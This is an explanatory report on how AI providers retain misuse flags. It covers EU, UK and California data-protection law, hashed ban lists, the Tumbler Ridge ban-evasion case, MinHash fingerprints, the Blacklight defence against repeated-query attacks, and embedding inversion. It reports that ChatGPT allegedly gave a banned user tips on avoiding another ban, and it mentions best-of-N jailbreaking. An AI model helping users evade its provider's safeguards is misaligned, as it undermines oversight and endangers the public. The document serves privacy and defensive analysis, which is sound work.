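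The UK kept the GDPR's definition of personal data when it left the EU. A bill that would have narrowed it lapsed before the 2024 election, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 didn't revive the change. *Breyer*, *YS* and *Nowak* predate the end of the Brexit transition, so they still form part of UK law unless a higher court departs from them. UK courts may take *SRB* into account but don't have to follow it. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepts that the same data can be personal in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's. It suggests testing this by asking whether a "motivated intruder", a determined person without specialist skills, could work out who someone is. An AI provider with its own account table could do so with much less effort.

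## Whether a provider may keep the signal after a deletion request

Suppose the bank's security trainer deletes the chat with the fake phishing email, then asks the provider to erase everything it holds about her, including safety flags. The flag is personal data for the provider, so if she lives in the EU, the GDPR governs how the provider must respond. It normally has a month to do so.

Pressing the delete button may not count as a request to erase the risk signal, because a provider could reasonably read the click as covering only that conversation. A written request to erase personal data covers the signal too, so the provider has to comply or explain why it won't.

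### Grounds for keeping the flag

Article 6 of the GDPR lists the lawful grounds for using personal data. Consent is a poor choice for safety records, because an abuser could withdraw it. A provider will more likely rely on its "legitimate interests". The Court of Justice (CJEU) set out three conditions for this ground in *Joined Cases C-26/22 and C-64/22* (2023). The provider must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the data for that interest, and the user's interests and rights must not override it.

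Having a legitimate interest is easy. The CJEU accepts a wide range of them, and the GDPR's preamble names fraud prevention as an example.

Need is harder to show, because the provider can't keep the signal if a less intrusive method would reasonably work just as well. For instance, it could delete a flag after 90 days unless another one arrives. To justify keeping the trainer's flag for years, the provider would have to explain why that rule would miss too much.

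The balancing of interests depends partly on what users reasonably expect. A published retention period helps the provider's case, but only a little if most users have never read it and believe that deleting a chat deletes everything.

Article 5 also limits storage. A provider may keep data that identifies someone only for as long as its purpose requires. The preamble, which the CJEU quoted in *Case C-474/24* (2026), calls for the storage period to be kept to a "strict minimum" and for controllers to set deadlines for erasure or periodic review. Anthropic's seven-year maximum for scores is such a deadline, but setting one doesn't show that three years would be too short. Article 5 also requires the controller to demonstrate that it complies. The most useful evidence would be a count of cases in which a flag in its sixth or seventh year helped catch someone whom newer flags would have missed.

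### Erasure and objection

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists the grounds for erasure under Article 17. A user can demand erasure if the provider no longer needs the data for its purpose, if it processed the data unlawfully, or if the user objects and the provider has no overriding reason to continue. Deleting the conversation doesn't automatically satisfy any of these grounds. The provider created the signal to prevent misuse, and may still need it for that purpose after the conversation is deleted.

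*Article 17 Right to Erasure*, an online guide, summarises the article's exceptions, which cover free expression, legal obligations, public tasks, public health, research and archives, and legal claims. The list doesn't include security or fraud prevention, so a provider that wants to keep a flag for safety can't simply invoke an exception. It has to show that none of the grounds for erasure applies.

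The exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or member state law, so a US court order, like the one that made OpenAI keep deleted chats, doesn't qualify. The exception for legal claims is more useful to a provider that has banned someone, because the user may sue and the provider would need its evidence. It is a weak reason to keep a spam flag that led to no action, because if the mere possibility of a lawsuit were enough, providers could refuse every deletion request.

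The trainer's best route is probably an objection under Article 21. She must give grounds relating to her particular situation, and she has good ones, since writing fake phishing emails is her job. The provider must then demonstrate "compelling legitimate grounds" that override her interests. In the 2023 judgment, the CJEU put the burden of proof on the controller and described such grounds as exceptional. A general statement that phishing is a serious problem would not meet that burden. While the provider considers her objection, she can require it to store the flag without using it, apart from a few permitted uses.

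A fraudster could send the same objection and lie about his job. If the provider still has the conversation, it can point to the stolen customer list he pasted there. If it has only "fraud, level 2", it has little evidence for answering either him or the person whose job is real. Deleting the text early is good for privacy but weakens the provider's case for keeping the score.

The Digital Omnibus could make it easier for a provider to justify keeping the signal. The Paypers reports that noyb reads Article 88bis of the Council's October text as presuming that companies that use or train AI have an overriding legitimate interest. Lewis Silkin describes the change more modestly, as clarifying the legal basis for AI "innovation and development". It isn't clear that a fraud flag on a customer's account would count as innovation or development. Even on noyb's reading, users would keep the right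 to object, which would limit the effect of the change.

### Labels that reveal health

Article 9 generally prohibits processing data that reveals someone's health, sex life, sexual orientation, political opinions or religion, unless one of a short list of conditions applies. A safety label can reveal such information indirectly.

The CJEU (2022) dealt with indirect disclosure in C-184/20, a Lithuanian case. Heads of organisations that received public money had to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. The court held that Article 9 covers data that reveals a sensitive fact through comparison or deduction. Otherwise, it reasoned, organisations could avoid the stricter rules whenever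 the sensitive fact had to be inferred.

Two years later, the CJEU (2024) applied this to orders for non-prescription medicines. An order is health data even though the customer may be buying for someone else, and the link to the customer's health only needs to hold "with a certain degree of probability".

The father whose question about his daughter was labelled "self-harm, severity 3" is in a similar position. The label suggests, with some probability, that he or someone close to him is injuring themselves. That probability may be lower than for a medicine order, because a novelist researching a chapter could get the same label. It is unclear how low the probability can go before Article 9 stops applying, so a provider would be unwise to assume that the label falls outside it.

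If Article 9 applies, legitimate interests are not enough. The provider would need one of the article's exceptions, such as the father's explicit consent, which he could withdraw, or a law that permits the storage for reasons of substantial public interest. The exception for protecting someone's life might apply in an emergency, but it would hardly cover a label kept for years afterwards.

The provider could avoid the problem by storing less detail. In C-474/24, which concerned Austria's practice of publishing doping bans, the CJEU held that an athlete's name and ban are not in principle health data. They can become health data if the notice names the substance and other information then reveals a medical condition. By the same reasoning, a bare "violation" label on the father's account would probably fall outside Article 9, although such a coarse label does little to prevent misunderstanding.

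### Labels that suggest a crime

Article 10 allows a private company to process data on criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or if EU or national law authorises the processing and provides safeguards. Whether "fraud (phishing)" counts as such data matters because it describes much of what providers scan for.

Article 10 can apply even though the trainer hasn't been convicted of anything. In *Case C-136/17*, decided in 2019, the CJEU treated information about legal proceedings against a person as data on "offences". In *What is criminal offence data?*, the UK regulator, the ICO, extends the rules to suspicion and unproven allegations because it believes these may be even more likely to cause unjustified harm. Ireland's *Data Protection Act 2018* also covers the "alleged commission of an offence". Irish law is especially relevant because most US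 and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, according to The Paypers.

Providers can reasonably reply that a classifier checks a message against a usage policy, a private set of rules for people who signed up, and that the usual penalty is losing an account. The CJEU excluded doping bans from Article 10 partly because they resemble disciplinary sanctions and apply only to athletes. It contrasted them with penalty points for traffic offences, which rest on rules for the general public.

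The reply works better for some labels than others. Plenty of spam breaks a usage policy without being a crime, and a level 1 spam flag is a minor allegation. Phishing is a crime, so a reviewer's note that a user ran a phishing campaign looks much more like an allegation of an offence. Renaming the label "category 4" shouldn't change that if everyone on the safety team knows it means fraud. No ruling has yet settled whether an automated flag counts as an allegation of an offence.

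Article 10 would not necessarily force the provider to delete the flag. The Irish Act allows processing that is necessary to prevent injury, damage or loss of property, or to pursue or defend legal claims, provided the controller has suitable safeguards. Ministers can also permit processing by regulation for fraud prevention and network security. But a knowing or reckless breach is a criminal offence punishable by up to five years in prison. A provider would find it much easier to show necessity for a confirmed malware seller than for every account ever flagged for fraud.

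### SCHUFA's three years

The closest EU precedent on long storage concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Two people, whom the court called UF and AB, had obtained a discharge from their remaining debts after insolvency. Germany's public insolvency register showed a discharge for six months. SCHUFA copied the entries into its database and kept them for three years, as the industry's code of conduct provided. They wanted their entries deleted and went to court when the data protection commissioner in Hesse refused to order it.

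The CJEU accepted that lenders have a legitimate interest in knowing whether a customer is likely to repay. But it considered the entries a serious interference with people's rights because they counted against anyone who wanted credit. A discharge is meant to let someone return to economic life, which the CJEU's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) called a matter of "existential importance". German lawmakers had already decided that the debtor's interests should prevail after six months when they set that limit for the register. SCHUFA therefore had no right to keep the entries beyond six months and had to delete them as soon as possible.

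The CJEU held that a code of conduct can't set looser conditions than Article 6, even if the competent regulator has approved it, as it had SCHUFA's. This applies directly to AI. A provider can't justify keeping the signal for seven years by pointing to its own retention policy or to an agreement among AI companies to use the same period. The court's view that longer storage needs a stronger justification also applies.

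The main reason SCHUFA lost does not apply to AI misuse flags. No law sets a retention period for them, so a provider has no official limit to exceed, and a fraud flag has no equivalent of the discharge that gave UF and AB a fresh start. SCHUFA also held its entries in case a lender asked for them, while an AI provider mostly uses its flags to protect its own service, and losing a chatbot account is rarely as bad as being refused a loan. If providers began to share flags with one another, the two situations would be much more alike, because one mistaken label could then count against the trainer at every service she tried.

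### The police DNA database

The European Court of Human Rights considered a much more intrusive kind of record in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). Police had taken fingerprints and DNA from S., a boy suspected of attempted robbery, and from Marper, a man accused of harassing his partner. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper. The law in England and Wales still let the police keep the data indefinitely.

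Some of the government's arguments resemble those for keeping risk scores. It argued that a DNA profile is just a sequence of numbers that few people can interpret, and that storing one has no real effect on anybody unless it matches a crime scene. The court rejected both arguments, holding that storage alone affects a person's private life. An older decision had found fingerprints harmless because they contain no "subjective appreciations" that a person might want to refute, but a fraud flag consists almost entirely of such judgments.

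The government also cited 181,000 profiles in the database that the police would have had to destroy under the earlier law. Of these, 8,251 (about 4.6%) later matched material from crime scenes, in cases that included 109 murders. The court found these figures impressive but incomplete, because they didn't show how many convictions had depended on keeping the profiles. In most of the government's specific examples, the new profile had matched an older crime-scene sample, so the police could have found the match without keeping the suspect's DNA forever.

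An AI provider could make the same mistake if it reported that 5% of banned users had a flag more than three years old and concluded that the old flags mattered. To show that they did, it would need to know how many of those users it would have missed without them.

The judges unanimously found a violation. They objected that the system was "blanket and indiscriminate", applying to people regardless of their age or the seriousness of the suspected offence, with no time limit and no independent review. They were also troubled that it treated people who had never been convicted the same as those who had. Scotland, by contrast, kept the DNA of unconvicted people only if they were adults charged with violent or sexual offences, and only for three years, with a possible two more if a judge agreed.

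The ruling doesn't bind an AI company because the European Convention on Human Rights applies to states, so the trainer couldn't sue her provider in Strasbourg. The ruling's reasoning can still influence a GDPR case, because EU courts weigh the right to private life when they balance interests, and the EU Charter gives that right the same meaning as the Convention does. But DNA is far more revealing than a severity score, and people can't switch police forces the way they can switch chatbots. Those differences justify giving a provider more freedom to keep data than the police had.

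Anthropic's rule is better than the one in *S. and Marper* in that it has a time limit and applies only to flagged conversations. But the maximum is the same for every category and severity of violation, so a single flag for spam can be kept as long as one for seeking help with a weapon. A published rule modelled on Scotland's would be easier to defend. It would set a short default period and allow an extension in serious cases if someone outside the enforcement team approved it.

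### When the user works for a business customer

Suppose a claims handler at the insurer with 3,000 employees leaves the company and asks it to erase her data. The insurer is the controller of the prompts she wrote at work, and the AI provider is its processor. The insurer decides whether the law requires erasure. If it does, the insurer instructs the provider to delete the text.

The provider may be the controller for its own safety flags. Under the GDPR, a processor that decides for itself why and how to use personal data becomes the controller for that use. Anthropic's API usage policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, provides for monitoring "to enforce our Usage Policy", which sounds like Anthropic's own purpose. Mistral's terms explicitly name the company as controller for its moderation. If the provider is the controller, the insurer can't order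 it to delete the flag, and the provider can't just refer the claims handler back to the insurer. She may have to send separate requests to the insurer and the provider.

If the provider knows her only as employee code 2207, it can decline to act on her request until she supplies enough information to find her records. She has probably never seen the code, so the insurer would have to look it up for her.

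A provider that calls itself a processor for everything can't keep the flags for its own purposes, though it might prefer that role because processors have fewer duties to users. When the service ends, a processor must delete or return personal data, whichever the customer chooses.

### California

A Californian user has a weaker claim. The right to delete in section 1798.105 of the CCPA covers information that a business collected "from the consumer". The trainer typed her prompt, but the provider calculated the severity score, so it may not have to delete the score.

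Even if the right covers the score, the CCPA has the exception that the GDPR lacks. A business can refuse to delete information that it reasonably needs to "help to ensure security and integrity", as long as the use is proportionate. The Act defines that phrase to include resisting malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal actions and protecting people's physical safety. A phishing flag easily fits this definition. The father's self-harm label might qualify under physical safety for a short time, but keeping it would be hard to call proportionate once the danger had passed.

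Under California's regulations, a business that relies on the exception to refuse a deletion request must explain why, delete whatever the exception doesn't cover, and use the rest only for the purpose that justified keeping it. The Act also prohibits keeping personal information for longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose the business disclosed. But Californians can't shift the burden to the provider by objecting, as EU users can, and the provider never has to show "compelling" grounds.

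### A minor flag and a confirmed violation

Two hypothetical users each ask a provider to erase everything. One received a single level 1 spam flag six years ago and has had none since. No reviewer ever looked at the flag, and the text was deleted long ago. The other user spent a week building ransomware. A reviewer read the conversations and confirmed the violation a year ago, and the provider banned him and still has the text.

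| What the provider must show | Spam flag after six years | Confirmed ransomware after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest | Yes, but a slight one | Yes |
| No less intrusive method would work as well | Probably can't | Yes, a ban needs a record |
| The user's interests don't override | Doubtful | Likely |
| Compelling grounds, if the user objects | Almost certainly can't | Probably can |
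| Permission under Article 10, if it applies | Unlikely to apply | Likely to apply; Irish law could permit it |
| California's security exception | Weak, since six years looks disproportionate | Strong |

In the EU, the provider should erase the spam flag. Six years without another flag suggest that it is not part of a slow pattern, which would be the provider's best argument for keeping it. A provider with good data on how much detection is lost when flags expire might defend keeping some categories longer, but it would struggle to do so for one unreviewed spam flag.

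The provider can probably keep the ransomware record, though not indefinitely. In the doping case, the CJEU held that publishing an athlete's name for longer than the ban lasts would be disproportionate. The length of the user's ban is therefore a sensible starting point, but a provider might justify keeping the record somewhat longer because an internal record does less harm than a public one. If the ban is permanent, the provider should still review the record from time to time. The user is entitled to have chats unrelated to the ransomware erased, such as those about his holiday.

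## What hashed identifiers and text fingerprints can match and reveal

If a provider permanently bans the user who built ransomware, it can check later sign-ups against hashes of his email address, phone number and card number. A provider can also hash text to recognise a repeated prompt without storing it. Both methods work, but hashes hide phone numbers and short phrases much less well than companies often claim, and a user who changes the hashed detail no longer matches.

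### Why a plain hash hides little

A thief who steals a list of hashes has to guess the inputs. For phone numbers this is easy, because ten digits allow at most 10 billion of them. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* gives the speed of one gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, as about 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes per second. The time to hash every possible number is therefore

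$$\frac{10^{10}}{2.77 \times 10^{10}} \approx 0.36 \text{ seconds}$$

Looking up the results in the stolen list takes somewhat longer, but not long enough to protect anyone. One pass covers the whole list, whatever its size.

Hashed card numbers take longer to crack. The last digit of a 16-digit card number is a check digit computed from the others, which leaves at most 10¹⁵ possibilities. Trying them all would take about ten hours. The opening digits identify the bank, so a thief interested in one bank's customers would need less than a second. There is no complete list of email addresses, but a thief can hash addresses from old data breaches and look for matches.

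| Identifier | Time to hash every value on one card | How a banned user avoids a match | Who else might match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit phone number | 0.36 seconds | A new number | The number's next owner |
| 16-digit payment card | About 10 hours | A different card | A relative who shares the card |
| Email address | No complete list; under a second for 10 billion known addresses | A new free address | Someone who shares the inbox |
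| Random 128-bit browser ID | Not feasible | Clearing cookies or changing browser | Anyone who uses the same computer |

A provider can slow the thief down with bcrypt, a password hash function designed to be slow. At the setting in the Tom's Hardware test, the same card computes about 304,800 bcrypt hashes per second and needs nine hours to hash all the phone numbers. *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds* (maxdha, 2025), a post on a password-cracking forum, reports about 9,900 hashes per second for each card at a more demanding setting. At that rate, one card would need roughly 12 days, and 12 cards could finish in a day.

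Password systems normally add a different random value, called a salt, to each entry, so that a thief has to start again for each one. This works badly for a ban list because the provider doesn't know which entry to compare with a new user, so it would have to hash the user's number once for each salt. With a million bans, that would take about 100 seconds per sign-up on the same card. If all entries share one salt, the provider needs only one hash per sign-up, but the thief needs only one 12-day search for the entire list.

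### The Federal Trade Commission's warning

*No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), a post by staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warns companies not to claim that hashing makes data anonymous or act as if it does. The FTC takes companies to court over misleading privacy claims. The post appeared on 24 July 2024 and restated a long-held view, according to DLA Piper's *FTC reiterates that hashed and pseudonymized data is still identifiable data* (2024). Ed Felten, the agency's former chief technologist, wrote in 2012 that a computer could reverse a hashed US Social Security number in less time than it takes to fetch a cup of coffee, and FTC staff now say it takes seconds.

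A company can sometimes recognise a person from a hashed identifier without reversing the hash. Nomi, the subject of a 2015 FTC case, tracked shoppers by their phones' MAC addresses, which identify devices on a network. It hashed the addresses before storing them, but the same phone always produced the same hash, so Nomi could still recognise a returning shopper.

In its case against the online counselling service BetterHelp, the agency alleged that the company had sent Facebook hashed email addresses, knowing that Facebook would work out whose they were. A company with its own customer list can do this by hashing every address on it and looking for matches. If one AI provider sent another a plainly hashed list of banned users, the second could learn in the same way which of its own customers were on it. (The list would then be personal data in its hands too.)

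The staff also acknowledged that secure hash functions have valid security uses. Their objection doesn't rule out a hashed ban list, but a provider that called the list "anonymous" would be making the claim they warned against.

### What a secret key changes

A keyed hash stops a thief who has only the list of hashes from recovering the phone numbers. The thief can't check guesses at the phone numbers without the key, and no computer can search every possible value of a random 256-bit key.

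An employee with access to both the key and the list could still test all 10 billion numbers within seconds. A court could also order the provider to check whether a particular person's number is on the list.

A company can protect the key by keeping it in a separate device that computes hashes on request but never releases the key. If the device answers only 100 requests per second, testing every phone number would take more than three years. The sign-up page can also reveal bans if it rejects a number before checking who owns it. Anyone could then type in a colleague's number and learn that the colleague had been banned. Sending a code to the phone first would prevent this.

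Changing the key stops new records from matching old ones. The provider no longer has the old phone numbers, so it can't recompute the old entries with the new key alone. For the old bans to still work, it has to keep the old key and hash each new sign-up's phone number under every key still in use.

This gives the provider a practical way to enforce a time limit. Suppose it uses a new key each year and keeps each key for three years after that year ends. When it destroys the 2026 key at the end of 2029, nobody can match a new sign-up to a ban from 2026, even if copies of the list survive in backups. Destroying one 32-byte key is easier than finding every copy of a database. But the provider has to destroy every copy of the key, since one forgotten copy would make the whole list usable again.

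With a yearly key, the entries for all bans from that year would also expire on the same day, so the ransomware seller's entry would last no longer than a spammer's. To keep serious cases longer, the provider would need to use a separate key for them from the start.

Destroying the key doesn't erase the codes themselves. If two banned accounts used the same phone number, their entries still match each other.

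### The second account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people at her home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, but she had opened another. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February.

An automated system detected the first account in June 2025, and human reviewers then examined it. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". Its system for recognising banned users who try to return, including those banned over violent activity, missed the second account. OpenAI discovered that account only after the attacker's name became public, and then told the police.

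O'Leary promised that OpenAI would better detect people who evade bans, prioritizing the most dangerous offenders. She also wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for contacting the police and would now report the June 2025 account. In April, OpenAI told The Guardian that it had already improved its detection of repeat violators, according to Știrile ProTV's *ChatGPT, chemat în judecată de familiile victimelor atacului armat din Canada*. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists banning a user's other accounts and trying to stop the user from opening new ones among the company's possible responses to a violation.

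None of these statements explains how the detection works. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it hashes identifiers, which ones it compares, or whether the two accounts had any in common. A simple comparison of identifiers, hashed or not, could have connected the accounts if both had used the same phone number or payment card, but it would have found no match if she had registered with new details.

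Lawyers for the victims' families claim that OpenAI tells people whose accounts it has shut down that they can immediately open a new one with a different email address, according to AFP's *OpenAI facing ‘waves’ of lawsuits over mass shooting* (2026). A hash of the old address couldn't match the new one, so a ban list based on email would miss anyone who followed that advice. The lawsuits also allege that the safeguards OpenAI described "did not exist", as Dupré reports in *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter*. That contradicts O’Leary's letter, and outsiders can't tell which account is true without seeing the system. When victims filed 30 more complaints in September, OpenAI still said it hadn't known about the second account before the shooting, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

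Later that month, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had given the attacker tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). The Canadian government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, and the journalist was still seeking answers from the company (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). The tips could have been about wording prompts rather than registering, so we can't tell from them why the detection system failed.

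A provider can also catch a returning user without linking the accounts, if conversations on the new account trigger their own flag. In the letter, O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would periodically review the thresholds at which its systems flag possible violence. A lower threshold would catch more people like the attacker, but it would also flag more harmless users, such as novelists and worried parents.

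### Recognising a prompt that has changed slightly

An exact hash of a text works even less well against someone who wants to avoid a match, because adding one space changes the whole code. A *similarity fingerprint* is a short code that stays mostly the same after a small edit. MinHash, a common method for making one, begins by cutting a text into shingles, the overlapping runs of words that Google keeps for one of its Gemini models. Take this prompt:

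> write an email asking customers to reset their passwords

Its nine words make seven three-word shingles, from "write an email" to "reset their passwords". If the sender changes "passwords" to "PINs", only the last shingle changes. The two versions share six shingles and have eight different ones between them, so their similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75$$

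where $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of shingles. This measure is the Jaccard similarity.

MinHash estimates this similarity without storing the shingles. A program hashes every shingle in a text and keeps only the smallest result. Each of the eight shingles has the same chance of producing the smallest hash overall. The program keeps the same number for both texts if that shingle is one of the six they share, and different numbers otherwise. The chance of agreement is therefore 6/8, the same as the similarity. With 100 different hash functions, about 75 of the 100 numbers stored for each text should agree. At eight bytes each, those 100 numbers take up 800 bytes, however long the text is.

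The position of an edit matters in a short prompt. Changing "customers" to "clients" alters three shingles instead of one, and the similarity falls to 4/10. In a 2,000-word text, the same kind of edit would leave the similarity at about 99.7%. MinHash is therefore best at recognising long passages that are copied and pasted, such as a jailbreak prompt circulating on a forum. It would miss "draft a message telling clients to choose a new login", which makes much the same request but shares no shingles with the original.

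### What a text fingerprint can reveal

Fingerprints can reveal short texts, just as hashes reveal phone numbers, because there are few enough possible inputs to hash them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 common words allows 10¹² three-word shingles. The graphics card from the phone-number example could hash all of them in 36 seconds. With 100 hash functions that each take as much computation as SHA-256, it would need about an hour.

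The phishing prompt has only seven shingles, so its 100 stored numbers would almost certainly cover all of them. A thief could recover the shingles and reconstruct the whole prompt by joining those that overlap, such as "write an email" and "an email asking". For a 2,000-word conversation, 100 stored numbers would expose at most 100 of 1,998 shingles, or about 5%. Unusual names and words outside the thief's list would stay hidden. A secret key would stop this attack by outsiders, as it does for phone numbers.

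The key holder can still test a guess. For example, an employee might paste a confidential memo into a chatbot and then delete the chat. If the provider keeps a fingerprint of the memo linked to the account, anyone who can make the provider search for the memo can find out who pasted it. Police who now serve "reverse-prompt warrants" could use such a search even if the provider had deleted every conversation.

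### Blacklight

Fingerprints are more useful when an attack requires sending almost the same thing many times. Li, Shan and colleagues proposed an early system for detecting such attacks in *Blacklight* (2020) and presented a stronger version at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. It protects image classifiers from attackers who want, for example, a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign. The attacker submits an image, sees how the classifier labels it, changes a few pixels and tries again, often thousands of times.

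The 2022 version processes each image in four steps:

1. It adds a secret random pattern and rounds the pixel values, so that tiny changes usually disappear.
2. It lays the values out in one long row and cuts the row into overlapping segments. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels gives 3,053 segments of 20 values.
3. It hashes each segment together with another secret value and keeps the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order.
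4. It rejects the image if more than 25 of those hashes match the fingerprint of any earlier image.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on eight attacks and four image-recognition tasks. It detected every attack, usually within two to eight queries, though one slow-moving attack took 18 to 42. When Blacklight rejected the images it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Without Blacklight, six of the eight attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on the largest set of images.

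Blacklight makes this comparison regardless of who sent an image, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. An older defence that banned accounts did much worse. In one example, an attacker who kept switching accounts got answers to 322 of 328 queries. Blacklight rejects the query and leaves the account alone, so a false positive means a harmless user loses one answer.

Such mistakes were fairly rare. Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of a million ordinary images and 1.74% of video frames, which naturally resemble one another. A million fingerprints took up about 2 gigabytes.

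Li and colleagues expected the operator to clear the stored fingerprints every day or two to save space. In the 2020 version, they suggested changing the secret value in the hashes at the same time, so that new fingerprints wouldn't match old ones even if someone had kept a copy. Keeping fingerprints for only a day or two works for detecting an attack that needs thousands of queries, but not for detecting slow, repeated misuse.

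They also adapted Blacklight to text and tested it on film reviews. The three attacks repeatedly altered a review until a classifier misjudged it. Blacklight caught each attack at the second query on average, with a false positive rate of 0.49%. Researchers have since developed adaptive attacks that weaken defences of this kind.

The test on film reviews is only limited evidence about chatbots, because its attackers had to stay close to one original text, while someone who wants a phishing email can ask for it in completely different words. The closest chatbot equivalent is best-of-N jailbreaking, which tries hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, but scrambled spelling could still change most of the shingles.

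Harmless chatbot users also send near-identical text far more often than the people in Blacklight's tests. An insurer's software may send the same 500 words of instructions with every claim, and a whole class may paste in the same homework question. A provider that rejected every near-copy would block both the insurer and the class. It could instead compare new prompts only with fingerprints of prompts a reviewer has confirmed as harmful, but it would then miss any attack that nobody had reviewed.

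Embeddings, which Brown and colleagues use in their monitor, are more likely to match the phishing prompt with its paraphrase, but they retain much more of the text's meaning.

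## Whether deleted text can be recovered from embeddings and classifier outputs

If a provider deletes a phishing prompt but keeps its embedding to recognise paraphrases later, someone who obtains the embedding has a fair chance of working out what the user typed. They would learn almost nothing about the wording from a fraud label, partly because a label can hold much less information than an embedding.

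### How much each record can hold

Embeddings commonly contain 768 numbers. If the provider stores each number in 16 bits, an embedding of that size takes 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits. A label with one of 10 harm categories and one of four severity levels holds at most log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits.

The prompt "write an email asking customers to reset their passwords" is about ten tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process). Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,256, the size used by Llama 3.2, takes about 17 bits, so the prompt needs at most 170 bits. The embedding can hold 72 times that amount, but the label is too small to hold the prompt at all. Among a million different prompts, at least 25,000 must share a label, so nobody could tell from the label which of them the user sent.

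Capacity only sets an upper limit on how much text could be recovered; it doesn't prove that anyone can recover it. A SHA-256 hash has 256 bits, enough to give practically every ten-token prompt its own code, but an attacker who guesses nine of the ten tokens correctly gets a completely different hash and can't tell that the guess was close. Similar texts have similar embeddings, so an attacker with an embedding can tell when guesses are getting closer to the original text.

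Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a list of numbers can hold in practice. They adjusted one list for each text until a language model could reproduce the text from it. For Llama-3.2-1B, each list had 2,048 numbers and a theoretical capacity of 32,768 bits. About 2,120 bits (6.5%) were usable, which was enough for 512 tokens of a book. These lists were made only to reproduce the text. An ordinary embedding probably preserves less of the exact wording because it has to place similar texts close together.

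### Guess, embed, compare, correct

*Embedding inversion* means reconstructing a text from its embedding. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced Vec2Text, the attack that most later work builds on. If $e$ is the stolen embedding and $\phi$ is the embedding model, the attacker wants the text

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

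where cos is the cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. There are far too many texts to try them all, so Vec2Text searches in steps:

1. A language model that has learned from pairs of texts and embeddings makes a first guess.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model.
3. A program compares the result with the stolen embedding.
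4. A second language model rewrites the guess, using its wording, both embeddings and the difference between them.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the guess stops getting closer.

In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about the German painter Nabo Gass. The first guess, with a similarity of 0.85, had his name right but his birth date and birthplace wrong. By the fourth round, the guess matched the original exactly, including the commas.

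Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token passages (roughly 24 words) exactly from embeddings made by GTR, an open model, using up to 50 rounds and several candidate texts at each step. It recovered 60.9% from OpenAI's older text-embedding-ada-002. With only 20 rounds and a single candidate, the rate for GTR was 40%.

Length made a much bigger difference. For texts of about 81 tokens, the exact recovery rate from OpenAI's embeddings fell to 8%, though the average reconstruction still scored 84 out of 100 for matching tokens. Morris and colleagues also tried hospital notes with invented patient names. They recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but got 89% of the full names right, and the names might matter most to a patient.

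Besides the stolen embedding, the attacker in these experiments could query the embedding model freely and had millions of texts with matching embeddings to learn from. This is a realistic assumption for a commercial model. Embedding 5 million passages cost about $35 at 2023 prices, and training the slowest attack took two days on four graphics cards.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the experiments with the models that Morris and colleagues had released and got nearly the same results, with 94% of texts recovered exactly at 32 tokens and 8.1% at about 81. It also found that the attack model trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts from OpenAI's embeddings. Morris and colleagues had used a separate model for those texts but never released it. An attacker may therefore need to train several models to cover chatbot prompts of different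 lengths.

Shorter texts are easier to recover from embeddings, so it matters how much text the provider puts in each one. If it computes one embedding for a whole 2,000-word conversation, an attacker will probably learn the topic and some details. But Brown and colleagues' misuse monitor computes one for each request, and many chatbot requests are only a sentence or two. An attacker would recover far more of a conversation from embeddings of forty short requests than from a single embedding of the whole conversation.

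### Newer models and attackers with less access

The attack still works on commercial embedding models, though they have changed since 2023. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) used Vec2Text on texts of 60 to 80 characters, slightly longer than the phishing prompt. Ignoring differences in capitals and spacing, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health instructions from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. From Mistral's mistral-embed, they recovered 18.5% and 31.6%. Recovery was lowest for short pieces of code, at 9.8% from OpenAI's model and 7% from Mistral's.

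These rates are well below 92%, but they don't show that newer models are safer, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction with one candidate at a time. Under the same limits, they recovered just 11.1% of the general instructions from embeddings made by GTR, the model behind the 92% figure.

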